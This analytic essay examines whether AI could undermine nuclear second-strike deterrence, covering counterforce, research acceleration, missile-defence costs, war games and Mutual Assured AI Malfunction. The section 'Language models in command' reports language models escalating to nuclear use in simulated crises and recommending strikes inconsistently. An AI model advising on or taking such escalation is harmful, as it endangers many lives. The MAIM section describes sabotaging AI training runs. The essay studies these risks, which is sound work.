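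An ability to limit damage can create pressure to pre-empt even when it falls far short of disarming the enemy. Suppose that an enemy attack would destroy twenty American cities, and that an American first strike would reduce the retaliation to two. A president who cared only about the expected number of cities lost would do better to strike first if the chance of an enemy attack was above 10 per cent. If the strike could reduce the loss only to ten cities, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. If it could not reduce the loss at all, striking first would never help. The enemy can make the same calculation.

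Lieber and Press still think the capability is worth having. A country that is losing a conventional war to the United States may use nuclear weapons to force a halt, since its leaders can expect prison or death if they lose. The danger of nuclear attack is then already high, and being able to destroy the country's remaining nuclear weapons might save many lives or persuade it to give up. Glaser and Fetter reply that, against China, the United States and its allies have enough conventional strength to do without the capability. Seeking it, they argue, would push China to launch hastily and build weapons faster, for an advantage that China could erase.

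The two sides differ mainly over why leaders would escalate. Better counterforce reduces the harm if desperate leaders would escalate anyway, but it makes harm more likely if they would escalate because they feared losing their weapons. Glaser and Fetter have the stronger argument about China, because it can keep ahead of American efforts. Lieber and Press have a better case about a country such as North Korea, which has much less room and money to respond.

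### The great powers and small arsenals in 2026

No great power in 2026 is close to being able to disarm another. To disarm the United States, an attacker would have to destroy its bombers and 400 missile silos, which might be empty when the warheads arrived, and find every submarine at sea. Russia also has silos, and in a crisis it can disperse its mobile launchers and submarines to protect much of what a surprise attack might destroy. Even Lieber and Press, who have done most to argue that arsenals are becoming vulnerable, expect the most powerful countries to be able to keep survivable forces.

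China's ability to retaliate has improved the most. Glaser and Fetter judged in 2016 that the United States could still keep the damage from Chinese retaliation below McNamara's level, but could not prevent China from hitting ten cities. China's arsenal has since more than doubled. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, put it at about 350 deliverable warheads and expected it to double within a few years. They cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of the 350 would have left about 17, so the United States can probably no longer limit its losses to a few cities.

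*The Standstill Conundrum* is more pessimistic about the longer term. It suggests that sensors and data analysis could expose mobile missiles and submarines within 20 to 25 years of 2021, and that all the major nuclear powers would lose their protection at about the same time because none would fall far behind. It allows that equal vulnerability might be stable, but this seems doubtful because two countries that could each disarm the other would both have a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. A date in the 2040s also seems early given the search figures for submarines, at least unless research becomes much faster.

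Small arsenals are much less secure. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target has about a 90 per cent chance of destroying all of them if there are ten, compared with 5 per cent if there are 300. Existing American interceptors might then stop one or two missiles that escaped. Fetter and Sankaran also think North Korea is small enough that a boost-phase defence against its missiles might be possible. Britain is in a different position because its weapons are at sea. An attacker would need to destroy the submarines in port and find the only one normally on patrol, which is among the hardest targets in the world.

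A weak nuclear power can make up for some of this by dispersing its weapons early in a crisis or allowing more officers to fire them. Press describes these steps as risky in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, and they are most attractive to governments with the least money to spend on secure communications and safeguards against unauthorised use.

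## Forecasts of faster weapons development and of the time needed to respond

The judgement that no great power in 2026 is close to disarming another applies only to forces that exist or are already on order. Several writers on AI expect research to speed up so much that this judgement could be out of date within ten or fifteen years. Their forecasts bear on the last part of the timing argument, that a faster pace would remove the security that slow progress gave.

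### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI's intellectual work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, because raising and training more researchers takes decades. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs, by contrast, has risen about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, and refinements after training add perhaps another threefold gain. AI's faster growth makes little difference while its share of the work is small, but once the two shares are comparable, the combined total grows almost as fast as the AI part.

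The change could be abrupt. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI does a hundredth as much research as people do, and that AI research grows tenfold a year while human research grows by 4 per cent. After one year total research has risen by about 13 per cent, which would give a government little cause for worry. After two years the total has doubled, and after three it is eleven times what it was at the start.

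MacAskill and Moorhouse think the increase in research effort would be large enough to produce a century's worth of technical progress in under ten years, even though progress does not rise at a fixed rate with effort. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, to speed up less. Weapons research includes both kinds of work, since a program that recognises missile launchers needs mainly data and computers, while a new missile needs flight tests.

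To illustrate this pace, they imagine the century after 1925 unfolding ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

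The Cold War arms race looks less alarming if it runs ten times faster, because Soviet forces are exposed for two years instead of two decades. After Minuteman's first alert, the Soviet Union took about eight years to build dispersed silos and establish regular submarine patrols. At the faster pace, this takes less than ten months. Each weapon is still followed by the same countermeasure in the same order, and fewer leaders hold office during each period of vulnerability. But those leaders have a tenth of the time to understand a new weapon and argue about it, and their crews have a tenth of the time to find the faults in a new radar.

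MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up more than people and institutions. They compare a tenfold speed-up in technology, with people no faster than before, to living through the same century of inventions with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions are also slowed by their own timetables. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' public notice. Annual defence budgets impose a similar delay.

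*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND, presents opposing views on whether a faster race is more dangerous. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, so a shorter period leaves less room for miscalculation. Miles Brundage replies in effect that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's point is reasonable for uncertainty over who has the better AI, but the guessing about nuclear forces would continue after AGI arrived, because a government would still not know what weapons or sensors its rival's AI had helped to design.

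### Lead time against response time

The test that Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours compares how fast the attacker gains with how fast the defender responds. Suppose a country is developing a system that threatens its rival's forces, and that this work normally takes twenty years but takes two with AI. If the rival notices a quarter of the way through and starts to respond immediately, its response begins after five years without AI and after six months with it.

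| Answer | Time needed | 20-year programme | 2-year programme | 2-year programme, secret until deployed | 2-year programme, answers also ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys and netting | 3 months | Ready almost 15 years early | 15 months early | 3 months late | 18 months early |
| New silos | 4 years | 11 years early | 2½ years late | 4 years late | 13 months early |
| New submarine | 8 years | 7 years early | 6½ years late | 8 years late | 8 months early |
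| Refurbished warheads | 10 years | 5 years early | 8½ years late | 10 years late | 6 months early |

The defender can still field every countermeasure in time if both sides speed up equally. If only the attacker speeds up, countermeasures that are harder to develop than decoys arrive too late, and decoys do too if the attacker works in secret.

The response times are rough but have some basis. Pimpale thinks a country could cover remote roads with metal mesh and fabric tunnels within weeks or months (*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*). For silos, the best recent evidence is the large building programme China had under way by 2021. A silo protects nothing until it holds a working missile, so digging is only part of the response time.

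Submarines take longer to build. The US Navy formally began building the first of its twelve Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020. Gossrow (2026), in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery*, reports that delivery has slipped from 2027 to 2028 and that in April 2026 it was in danger of slipping beyond 2030. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who directs the Navy's submarine programmes, had calculated that the remaining work would take about four years at the shipyard's weekly pace at the time. By 20 July the yard had doubled its weekly output, and it later reached nearly 2.5 times the early-2026 rate by working round the clock, raising pay, improving its facilities and coordinating better with suppliers. A government can evidently speed up work on a submarine it is already building, but even if the yard meets the new date, the boat will have taken eight years, not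 counting its design.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives a still later date of 2031 for the submarine's completion, and adds that even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. According to the paper, which was written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, defence planning depends on how fast a country develops its own systems and how fast science gives its adversaries new options, and these two rates used to match. Generous, Cook and Pruet expect AI to increase the second rate much more than the first.

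Delays in building submarines would matter less if quicker measures could substitute in the meantime, but each of the quick measures protects only against particular threats. Netting can hide a truck from a satellite but does not protect a silo. A navy can broadcast recordings of a submarine to confuse listeners, or keep its submarines in waters it controls. Fearon reports a suggestion by Andrew Lim, his co-author on another article, that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow.

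Other quick measures are more dangerous. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that if the United States feared a drone attack on its president, it might let other people order a launch. More countries might copy the Soviet Dead Hand, perhaps with a version that fired unless someone sent a coded message at regular intervals. A weak state could threaten to explode a hidden stockpile in place, hoping the prospect of climate damage would deter everyone else. Goldstein and Salib think such steps would substantially increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

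A government with ten years' notice can protect itself with submarines and better communications. If it has only six months, it is limited to quicker measures, many of which make an accident more likely. A sudden advance could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war even if a disarming strike remained impossible.

### How much AI speeds up a whole project

The tenfold speed-up in the table is an assumption, and a demanding one. Pimpale points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about work that only partly speeds up. If AI does a share s of the work k times faster, the project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

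1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

If AI did half the work instantly, the project would still take half as long as before. To finish a twenty-year programme in two years, AI would have to do nine tenths of the work instantly, or about 91 per cent of it a hundred times faster. Flight tests, factory construction and crew training would have to fit within those two years.

The same limit applies to software, although nobody has to build a factory to make more of it. If AI lets programmers write code three times as fast, and writing code is a third of the work of releasing a product, the product still takes nearly four fifths as long as before. Testing is a further bottleneck for weapons. Pimpale expects that even an infinitely capable AI would at some point stop speeding up development, because it would have to wait for people to run experiments and report the results.

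AI could speed up a larger share of the work in computer security, where an attack consists largely of software. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, cites Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that showed it could find software flaws. He doubts that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but an attacker might use such flaws to delay a warning or make officers doubt it. Winter-Levy expects threatened states to use AI to strengthen their defences. Because attack and defence can both advance quickly in computer security, it is the field where a short window of vulnerability is most likely and a long one least likely.

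There is little direct evidence from weapons development. Generous and colleagues offer examples from nearby sciences. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, biologists would have needed until the 2070s to predict the shapes of proteins as accurately as the program AlphaFold did. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional ones, a speed that faster computers alone would not have reached until about 2045. Another system predicted nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken more than a century at the old rate of 2,500 a year. All three results are calculations, and turning a predicted material into a finished missile would still take much more work.

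As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they warn that a country that made one would keep it secret. They also complain that the American defence establishment can make little use of the best models, because it lacks the computers and its procurement is too slow. The government that leads in AI may therefore be slow to turn its lead into weapons.

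They think AI will help most with problems whose solutions are cheap to check, such as designing shaped charges (explosives that focus their blast), breaking codes and identifying undersea vehicles. Six specialists, each paid $20,000 a month, cost $1.4 million a year and might produce one promising idea in that time. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a code-breaking algorithm for a few hundred dollars. A disarming strike is nearly the opposite kind of problem, because an attacker can test many of its parts cheaply but can test the whole strike only in a nuclear war.

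Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, writes that turning a brilliant idea for a weapon into a force that can use it requires building factories and working out production methods. An armed service then has to make thousands of small decisions while its members disagree and withhold information from each other. Winter-Levy adds that armed forces also have to test new equipment and revise their doctrine, and that they take longer over both when a mistake could start a nuclear war.

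Such delays affect both sides, but they probably slow the attacker more. To disarm a major power, the attacker needs new satellites, sensors and interceptors that all work together, whereas the defender can do much of what it needs to by producing more of what it already knows how to build. The defender would lose this advantage if AI sped up construction as well as research and only the attacker had it.

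### Secret gains and visible ones

An attacker can also gain time by hiding what it is doing, which is easiest when the advance is only better software for analysing intelligence. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, so it would have plenty of data for such software to analyse.

Pimpale considers which parts of a disarming strike a country could prepare in secret. He thinks finding truck-mounted missiles is the part most likely to succeed, and that secrecy helps because the missiles stay exposed until their owner builds countermeasures. A country might disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as a data centre in space, although this would break the Outer Space Treaty. It could not disguise a large missile defence, which he thinks makes the plan workable because every search will miss something.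 He allows three to five years to build one.

Nuclear dominance would therefore be hard to achieve in secret. The capabilities an attacker can hide are not enough without a missile defence, and building one would give the rival several years' notice, about as long as it takes to build a field of silos. A leader might still attack without a missile defence, in peacetime, while most of the rival's forces were at their bases, but would be relying on software that nobody had ever tried in a war. The hidden capabilities would also be of little use for making threats, because the rival would start hiding its launchers as soon as it learned of them.

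The missile owner's first countermeasures would be cheap, but later ones might not be. In Pimpale's account, the owner covers its roads with fabric, and the searcher responds with satellites whose lasers can detect engine exhaust leaking through it. The owner then has to seal the tunnels and clean the exhaust, or run its launchers on electricity. The result resembles the tunnels that the United States considered for its MX missile and gave up in the 1980s. The owner has then lost most of the advantage of truck-mounted missiles, which was that they could use ordinary roads.

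### Could AI make disarming a rival affordable?

The rising price of hiding is part of Pimpale's broader argument that expense, more than physics, has prevented a successful first strike. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, nobody will try to build a complete defence. If AI reduces the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, the cost-exchange ratio reverses, and the rival must spend more on each added missile than the leading country spends to stop it. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, without any advance in robotics.

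He bases this on how much of the aerospace industry's work happens at desks. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending. Finance, legal work, sales and other overheads take 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent pays for building and launching the rockets, including materials and purchased parts.

These figures do not amount to a tenfold saving. If AI did all of the research and office work for nothing, the companies would still spend between a third and a half of what they spend now. To reach a tenth, they would also have to cut the cost of building and launching by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale replies that purchased parts also involve a great deal of desk work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components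 may be worth only a few thousand. Security clearances and paperwork add to the cost of military equipment. A tenfold saving is therefore conceivable, but only if suppliers automate as thoroughly as the companies that assemble the rockets.

Pimpale expects AI to cut the price of an American ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million. But each interceptor now has its own silo, which costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials that AI would not make much cheaper. The price of an interceptor and its silo would therefore fall from about $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold, unless several interceptors could share a site, as he suggests.

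He thinks 100,000 interceptors in orbit might cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each, assuming that launch prices fall to about $100 a kilogram. He also supposes that it takes 10,000 in orbit to keep one within reach of any given launch site, so stopping each extra missile from that site would cost $2 billion. If a missile and its silo cost $100 million, the rival would still have a twentyfold cost advantage, even after the savings he expects from AI.

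He fairly replies that the defence has to stop only the missiles that survive the first strike. If the strike destroys nine out of ten, the rival has to buy ten missiles to have one left, so each survivor costs it $1 billion. The next table shows how successful the strike must be before the defence costs less than the rival's missiles. The figure of 700 interceptors comes from the earlier rough calculation for a fast-burning missile, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives about 1,600 for a single North Korean Hwasong-18.

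| Interceptors in orbit for each missile stopped | Cost at $200,000 each | Share of missiles the first strike must destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | $140 million | 29% |
| 1,600 | $320 million | 69% |
| 10,000 | $2 billion | 95% |

The calculation leaves out the warheads that the attacker uses in the strike, interceptors that miss, and the cost of replacing satellites, all of which favour the rival. Even so, the argument is stronger than the twentyfold figure suggests, because a country that could reliably destroy most of a rival's missiles on the ground might afford to stop the rest. It is much weaker support for the idea that a missile defence could neutralise an intact arsenal, which Pimpale himself considers implausible.

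Pimpale's prices are also far below those in current American debate. Winter-Levy mentioned talk of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles. That is 175 times Pimpale's $20 billion. The larger sum would pay for a complete system and his for only one layer, but the difference still gives some idea of how much he expects AI and cheap launches to achieve.

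His argument that submarines could be found from space is weaker, because it depends on faint signals that may be physically impossible to detect. He estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rival. If submarines stay hidden, this could take much longer or might never succeed.

### Reasons to expect mutual vulnerability to last

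Fearon doubts that even a very large lead in AI would allow a country to escape retaliation. He objects to treating AGI as capable of anything that physics permits, since no policy could protect against that. Instead, he looks for tasks that would remain hard for it. For example, no machine could predict which of two plans a general would choose by tossing a coin in private, at least until the order went out. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, with no realistic test beforehand, so he cannot see how AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

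Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and Fearon sees no reason why a government could not smuggle in small nuclear devices and hide them in advance. Hiding devices this way might preserve deterrence, but it would put nuclear weapons where accidents and theft would be hard to prevent.

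Goldstein and Salib are less certain than Fearon, but they see the simplicity of nuclear weapons as another reason not to overestimate AI's powers. The first ones contained no computers, missiles can still fly with technology familiar to engineers of the 1950s, and the weapons are not connected to a network. They think an attacker might have more success against the systems that carry launch orders.

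Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon draws on. Geist argues that an attacker may never be able to combine the readings of many imperfect sensors into a reliable picture of where every weapon is. The computation required might grow so fast with the number of objects and sensors that no computer, even a quantum one, could finish it. Winter-Levy said he was not sure he would go that far. Results about the limits of computation often concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and an attacker might get good approximate answers to easier ones. An approximate answer would still miss some weapons, and that could be enough to defeat a disarming strike, though not an attempt at damage limitation.

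Geist also expects AI to help the hiding side by planning better deceptions. This argument is easier to accept, because if a decoy and a real launcher give off the same signals, even a better computer cannot use those signals to tell them apart.

Much of the disagreement between Fearon and Pimpale is about timing. Fearon describes a rival that has arranged its forces well and responds when it sees a threat. He accepts that how fast it responded would depend on politics and organisation, and that AGI could plausibly be more destabilising if it arrived faster. Pimpale mostly describes the years before the rival has adapted. Both could be right if mutual vulnerability returned after a gap of several years. The danger would then depend on whether a leader would act during that gap. Winter-Levy thinks the risks of acting would weigh heavily, because leaders know what a nuclear war looks like,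 while nobody knows how bad it would be to let another country win the race to AGI.

### Small nuclear powers, Russia and China

A country's own AI could shorten its response time, so forecasts differ between nuclear powers. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is most pessimistic about the small nuclear powers, which have fewer warheads and less varied forces. Most of them also depend heavily on stronger countries for trade, as North Korea depends on China for coal and food. The essay forecasts that they will be much more exposed to a disarming strike, and that they will lose much of their independence through economic weakness even if nobody attacks.

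North Korea's record is a reason to doubt the economic part of this forecast. Winter-Levy puts the combined American and South Korean economies at about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have been unable to make it give up things it cares about. It is not obvious why a larger economic advantage would succeed, unless it also paid for the ability to destroy North Korea's weapons.

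Russia has a large and varied arsenal but hardly any AI industry. According to the LessWrong essay, Russia would probably keep its arsenal after losing its other sources of influence as the American and Chinese economies grew explosively. It might eventually collapse from within, as the Soviet Union did, though Chinese computers and models could prevent this. Pimpale expects Russia's armed forces to use freely available models that are several years out of date, because relying on American or Chinese systems would be a security risk. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-year lag would equal thirty years of progress at the old rate.

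None of this would necessarily let anyone invade Russia. Fearon argues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however large the attacker's economy. Goldstein and Salib think the leading country would gain more in proxy wars, where a threat of nuclear retaliation is not credible. A country with a secure arsenal and no AI might therefore keep its territory but lose most of its influence abroad.

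The LessWrong essay doubts that the United States could overcome China, because China's own AI industry could improve its forces and help its leaders resist manipulation. As long as American leaders were unsure whether a first strike would work, China would have time to strengthen its forces, which would prolong the uncertainty. Pimpale is less confident of this. He puts the current American lead in AI at about seven months, but expects one country eventually to pull ahead as governments tighten secrecy and better AI speeds up further AI development. He does not know which country it will be, but thinks a slower race would favour China because of its industrial capacity.

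If AI made military research ten times faster in both countries, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the old rate. The United States was four years ahead with the atomic bomb and about seven with a modern missile submarine, so the technical gap would be no larger than those the superpowers lived through. China would also close it within seven months if it could build weapons as fast as it could invent them. If construction stayed at its present pace, new silos, which China has already begun to build, would take years to finish, and its safety would depend on having started them before the threat appeared.

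## War games, simulated crises and analysis of what rivals do beforehand

A government that doubts its new silos will be ready in time may act because it expects to lose its second-strike capability, years before any rival could take it away. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. Fear of a disarming strike could therefore lead to war even if such a strike were technically impossible.

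### What a frightened government could do

| Reaction | How it might preserve deterrence | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads | The attacker faces more targets than it can hit | The rival may build more too |
| Launch on warning | The missiles leave before the attacker's warheads land | A false alarm could start a war |
| Delegated or automated launch | Killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation | An officer or a machine could fire by mistake |
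| Sabotage of the rival's AI or weapons project | The project falls behind, which buys time | The rival may take it for the start of a larger attack |
| Preventive war | The attack may destroy the threat before it matures | War is certain and may become nuclear |

Launch on warning and delegated launch can restore deterrence but also make an accident more likely. Suppose a convincing false alarm reaches a leader once every ten years, and under launch on warning one in a hundred of these alarms would end in a launch. The policy then adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of nuclear war. It would still reduce the total risk if it cut the yearly chance of a disarming strike by more than that, and a frightened government will probably think it does. Building more warheads doesn't loosen control over the existing ones, but it takes years.

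According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave other people authority to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. The Soviet Dead Hand system kept a person involved. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. In 2019, the American writers Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own AI-based automated system because new weapons were shortening the time for a decision.

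### Threats that a machine would carry out

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. They asked 800 members of the British public to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin warns NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Each participant then read one of two stronger warnings, in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. In one, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

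After the vague warning, 35 per cent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would. The share strongly opposed to defying Putin was also higher when a computer would decide, at 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

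Two further experiments, on about 1,060 members of the public and 117 members of Parliament, left out the statement that a computer would have the final say. The three experiments together gave some evidence, though inconsistent, that automation strengthens a threat. Members of the public also thought an automated system was more likely to launch by accident, but the politicians did not.

The scenario is about blackmail by an invader, but a government worried that few of its weapons would survive an attack would have a similar incentive. It would mainly want to deter the attack, and it could make retaliation more believable by handing the decision to a machine. The rival would have to believe that the machine was switched on. In the experiment, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed this, but a real government might find it much harder to prove.

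Among war games with human players, those closest to the case of a threatened arsenal involve hacked nuclear command systems. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran them with military officers, officials and academics from around the world and published the results in 2023. As Schwartz and Horowitz report, many players who could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, most groups with this advantage did not launch a nuclear attack, but between 11 and 21 per cent did. Their position was somewhat like that of a country with a secret and temporary lead in AI, because a weakness of this kind may disappear as soon as the opponent finds it.

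### Language models in command

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. Each then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear threat or strike with a more extreme action.

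At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it. Opponents backed off after only a quarter of the nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one game out of six and lost every match against the other models. When it had a deadline, it used them in every game and won three quarters of the time. A government that sees a window of opportunity closing also has a deadline, so it might behave similarly. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the two.

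The rules favoured escalation. A player gained territory by using more force than its opponent, and enough territory won the game. A threat to destroy cities gained little until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so both players had a reason to use one. Mutual destruction happened only if both chose all-out war on the same turn, so a player could win with an all-out attack before its opponent could retaliate on the next turn. The game therefore lacked the reliable second strike that is supposed to restrain real governments.

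In one scenario, about fear of a disarming strike, each player was told that the other was preparing to attack and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation." Gemini made its deliberate choice of all-out war in this scenario, by the fourth turn. Because the instructions encouraged striking first, the choice is weak evidence of a general tendency to do so. In another game with the same scenario, however, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate.

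A much larger test found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

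GPT-5.2 took part in both tests, so different models do not fully explain the gap. Part of it arises because Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 27 per cent of games, whereas GPT-5.2 used them in 64 per cent. The scoring rules and an aggressive opponent probably account for much of the rest.

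The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, they sometimes recommended a nuclear threat or strike and sometimes something milder. Answers can also depend on the language of the question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one of two invented countries has nuclear weapons and only the language of the prompt varies. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

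A president's willingness to start a nuclear war presumably doesn't depend on the language of the briefing. Language models learn from human writing, including Cold War texts that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and they have no families or cities to lose. Payne thinks they could become a powerful tool for studying crises if researchers first checked them against human behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues did such a check in 2024 and found that models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. For now, these simulations are better evidence of the advice a leader might get from an AI system than of what the leader would do.

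Human players have no real stakes either, and nor does a member of Parliament who fills in a survey. Politicians usually respond to experiments much as the public does. A review of 162 paired experiments, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found effects in the same direction for both groups in more than 98 per cent of cases, though other studies have found larger differences on nuclear questions. These experiments are most useful for comparing two versions of the same situation. They cannot show how likely a president with a cyber weapon, or a lead in AI, would be to attack.

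### Very fast progress and the causes of war

Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2024 essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies Fearon's causes of war to a period in which AI automates research. Governments now keep many of their promises because they expect to deal with each other again and could be punished for cheating. A country that got far enough ahead might no longer fear punishment, so its rivals would have little reason to trust its promises. If a new technology were about to make a disarming strike possible, a country could have an incentive to start a war before the technology arrived. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also lists preventive war among the risks of a race.

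Fast progress would also strengthen Fearon's other main cause of war by giving governments more secrets that they couldn't reveal without helping a rival prepare. Leaders' personal interests might change too. Cotton-Barratt suggests that a dictator with powerful AI might hope to rule without anyone's support, and that even elected leaders might start to think the next election would not decide their future.

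He distinguishes two ways peace could fail. One, which he calls fundamental instability, is that there is no peaceful arrangement every side would prefer to keep. The other, which he calls failure to navigate, is that such an arrangement exists but leaders don't recognise it or agree on it in time. He thinks failure to navigate is probably easier to prevent. A slower pace of innovation would also most clearly help here, since leaders would have longer to understand their situation. It would help less with fundamental instability if technology would eventually make retaliation impossible anyway.

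### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government might be able to stop a dangerous AI project without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this possibility already deters countries from trying to dominate the world through AI, because any country that tried should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

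Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe actions that a threatened country could take. Spies first find out what the rival is doing. Insiders or hackers may then secretly corrupt the training of its AI, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant. If that isn't enough, the threatened country can openly attack the computers, their cooling or their power supply. Physical attacks on data centres come next, followed by wider hostilities, although they think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. A country could bury its data centres to protect them, but construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

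MAD relies on the threat of retaliation, but under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) a country threatens to attack first to stop a rival's research project. If the threat fails to deter the rival, the country has to carry out a small preventive attack or back down.

An attacker might have fairly little to lose from sabotage, since corrupting a training run need not kill anyone. That makes a threat of sabotage easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war. But formal models suggest that governments are more willing to act preventively when they have less to lose by it. Sabotage could therefore be a milder substitute for preventive war, or it could become so common that one attack eventually escalated.

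To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, improving cyber weapons so that nobody needs to use missiles, and letting rivals see which projects are harmless.

### Would a rival notice in time?

MAIM works only if each country can tell roughly how far the other's AI has advanced. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, gives several reasons to doubt that they can. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said they were surprised. A breakthrough might also come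 faster than intelligence agencies could confirm it, or happen in one of many separate laboratories.

Mistakes in either direction would be serious. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and order needless sabotage, or they might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. Each side would also know that the other was guessing, and might attack early because it expected to be attacked. Schelling's calculating players did not fall into such a spiral, but players with an unreliable warning system could, and intelligence on AI is much like such a system.

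Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is more optimistic about detection in *Crucial Considerations in ASI [artificial superintelligence] Deterrence*. He argues that the conditions for MAIM might not hold if AI progress were sudden, because China might not notice in time, or if it were slow, because the United States might never get far enough ahead to be worth stopping. He expects something in between, lasting months to years, which would probably give China time to notice and respond. He also thinks American companies are unlikely to be secure enough to keep Chinese spies out.

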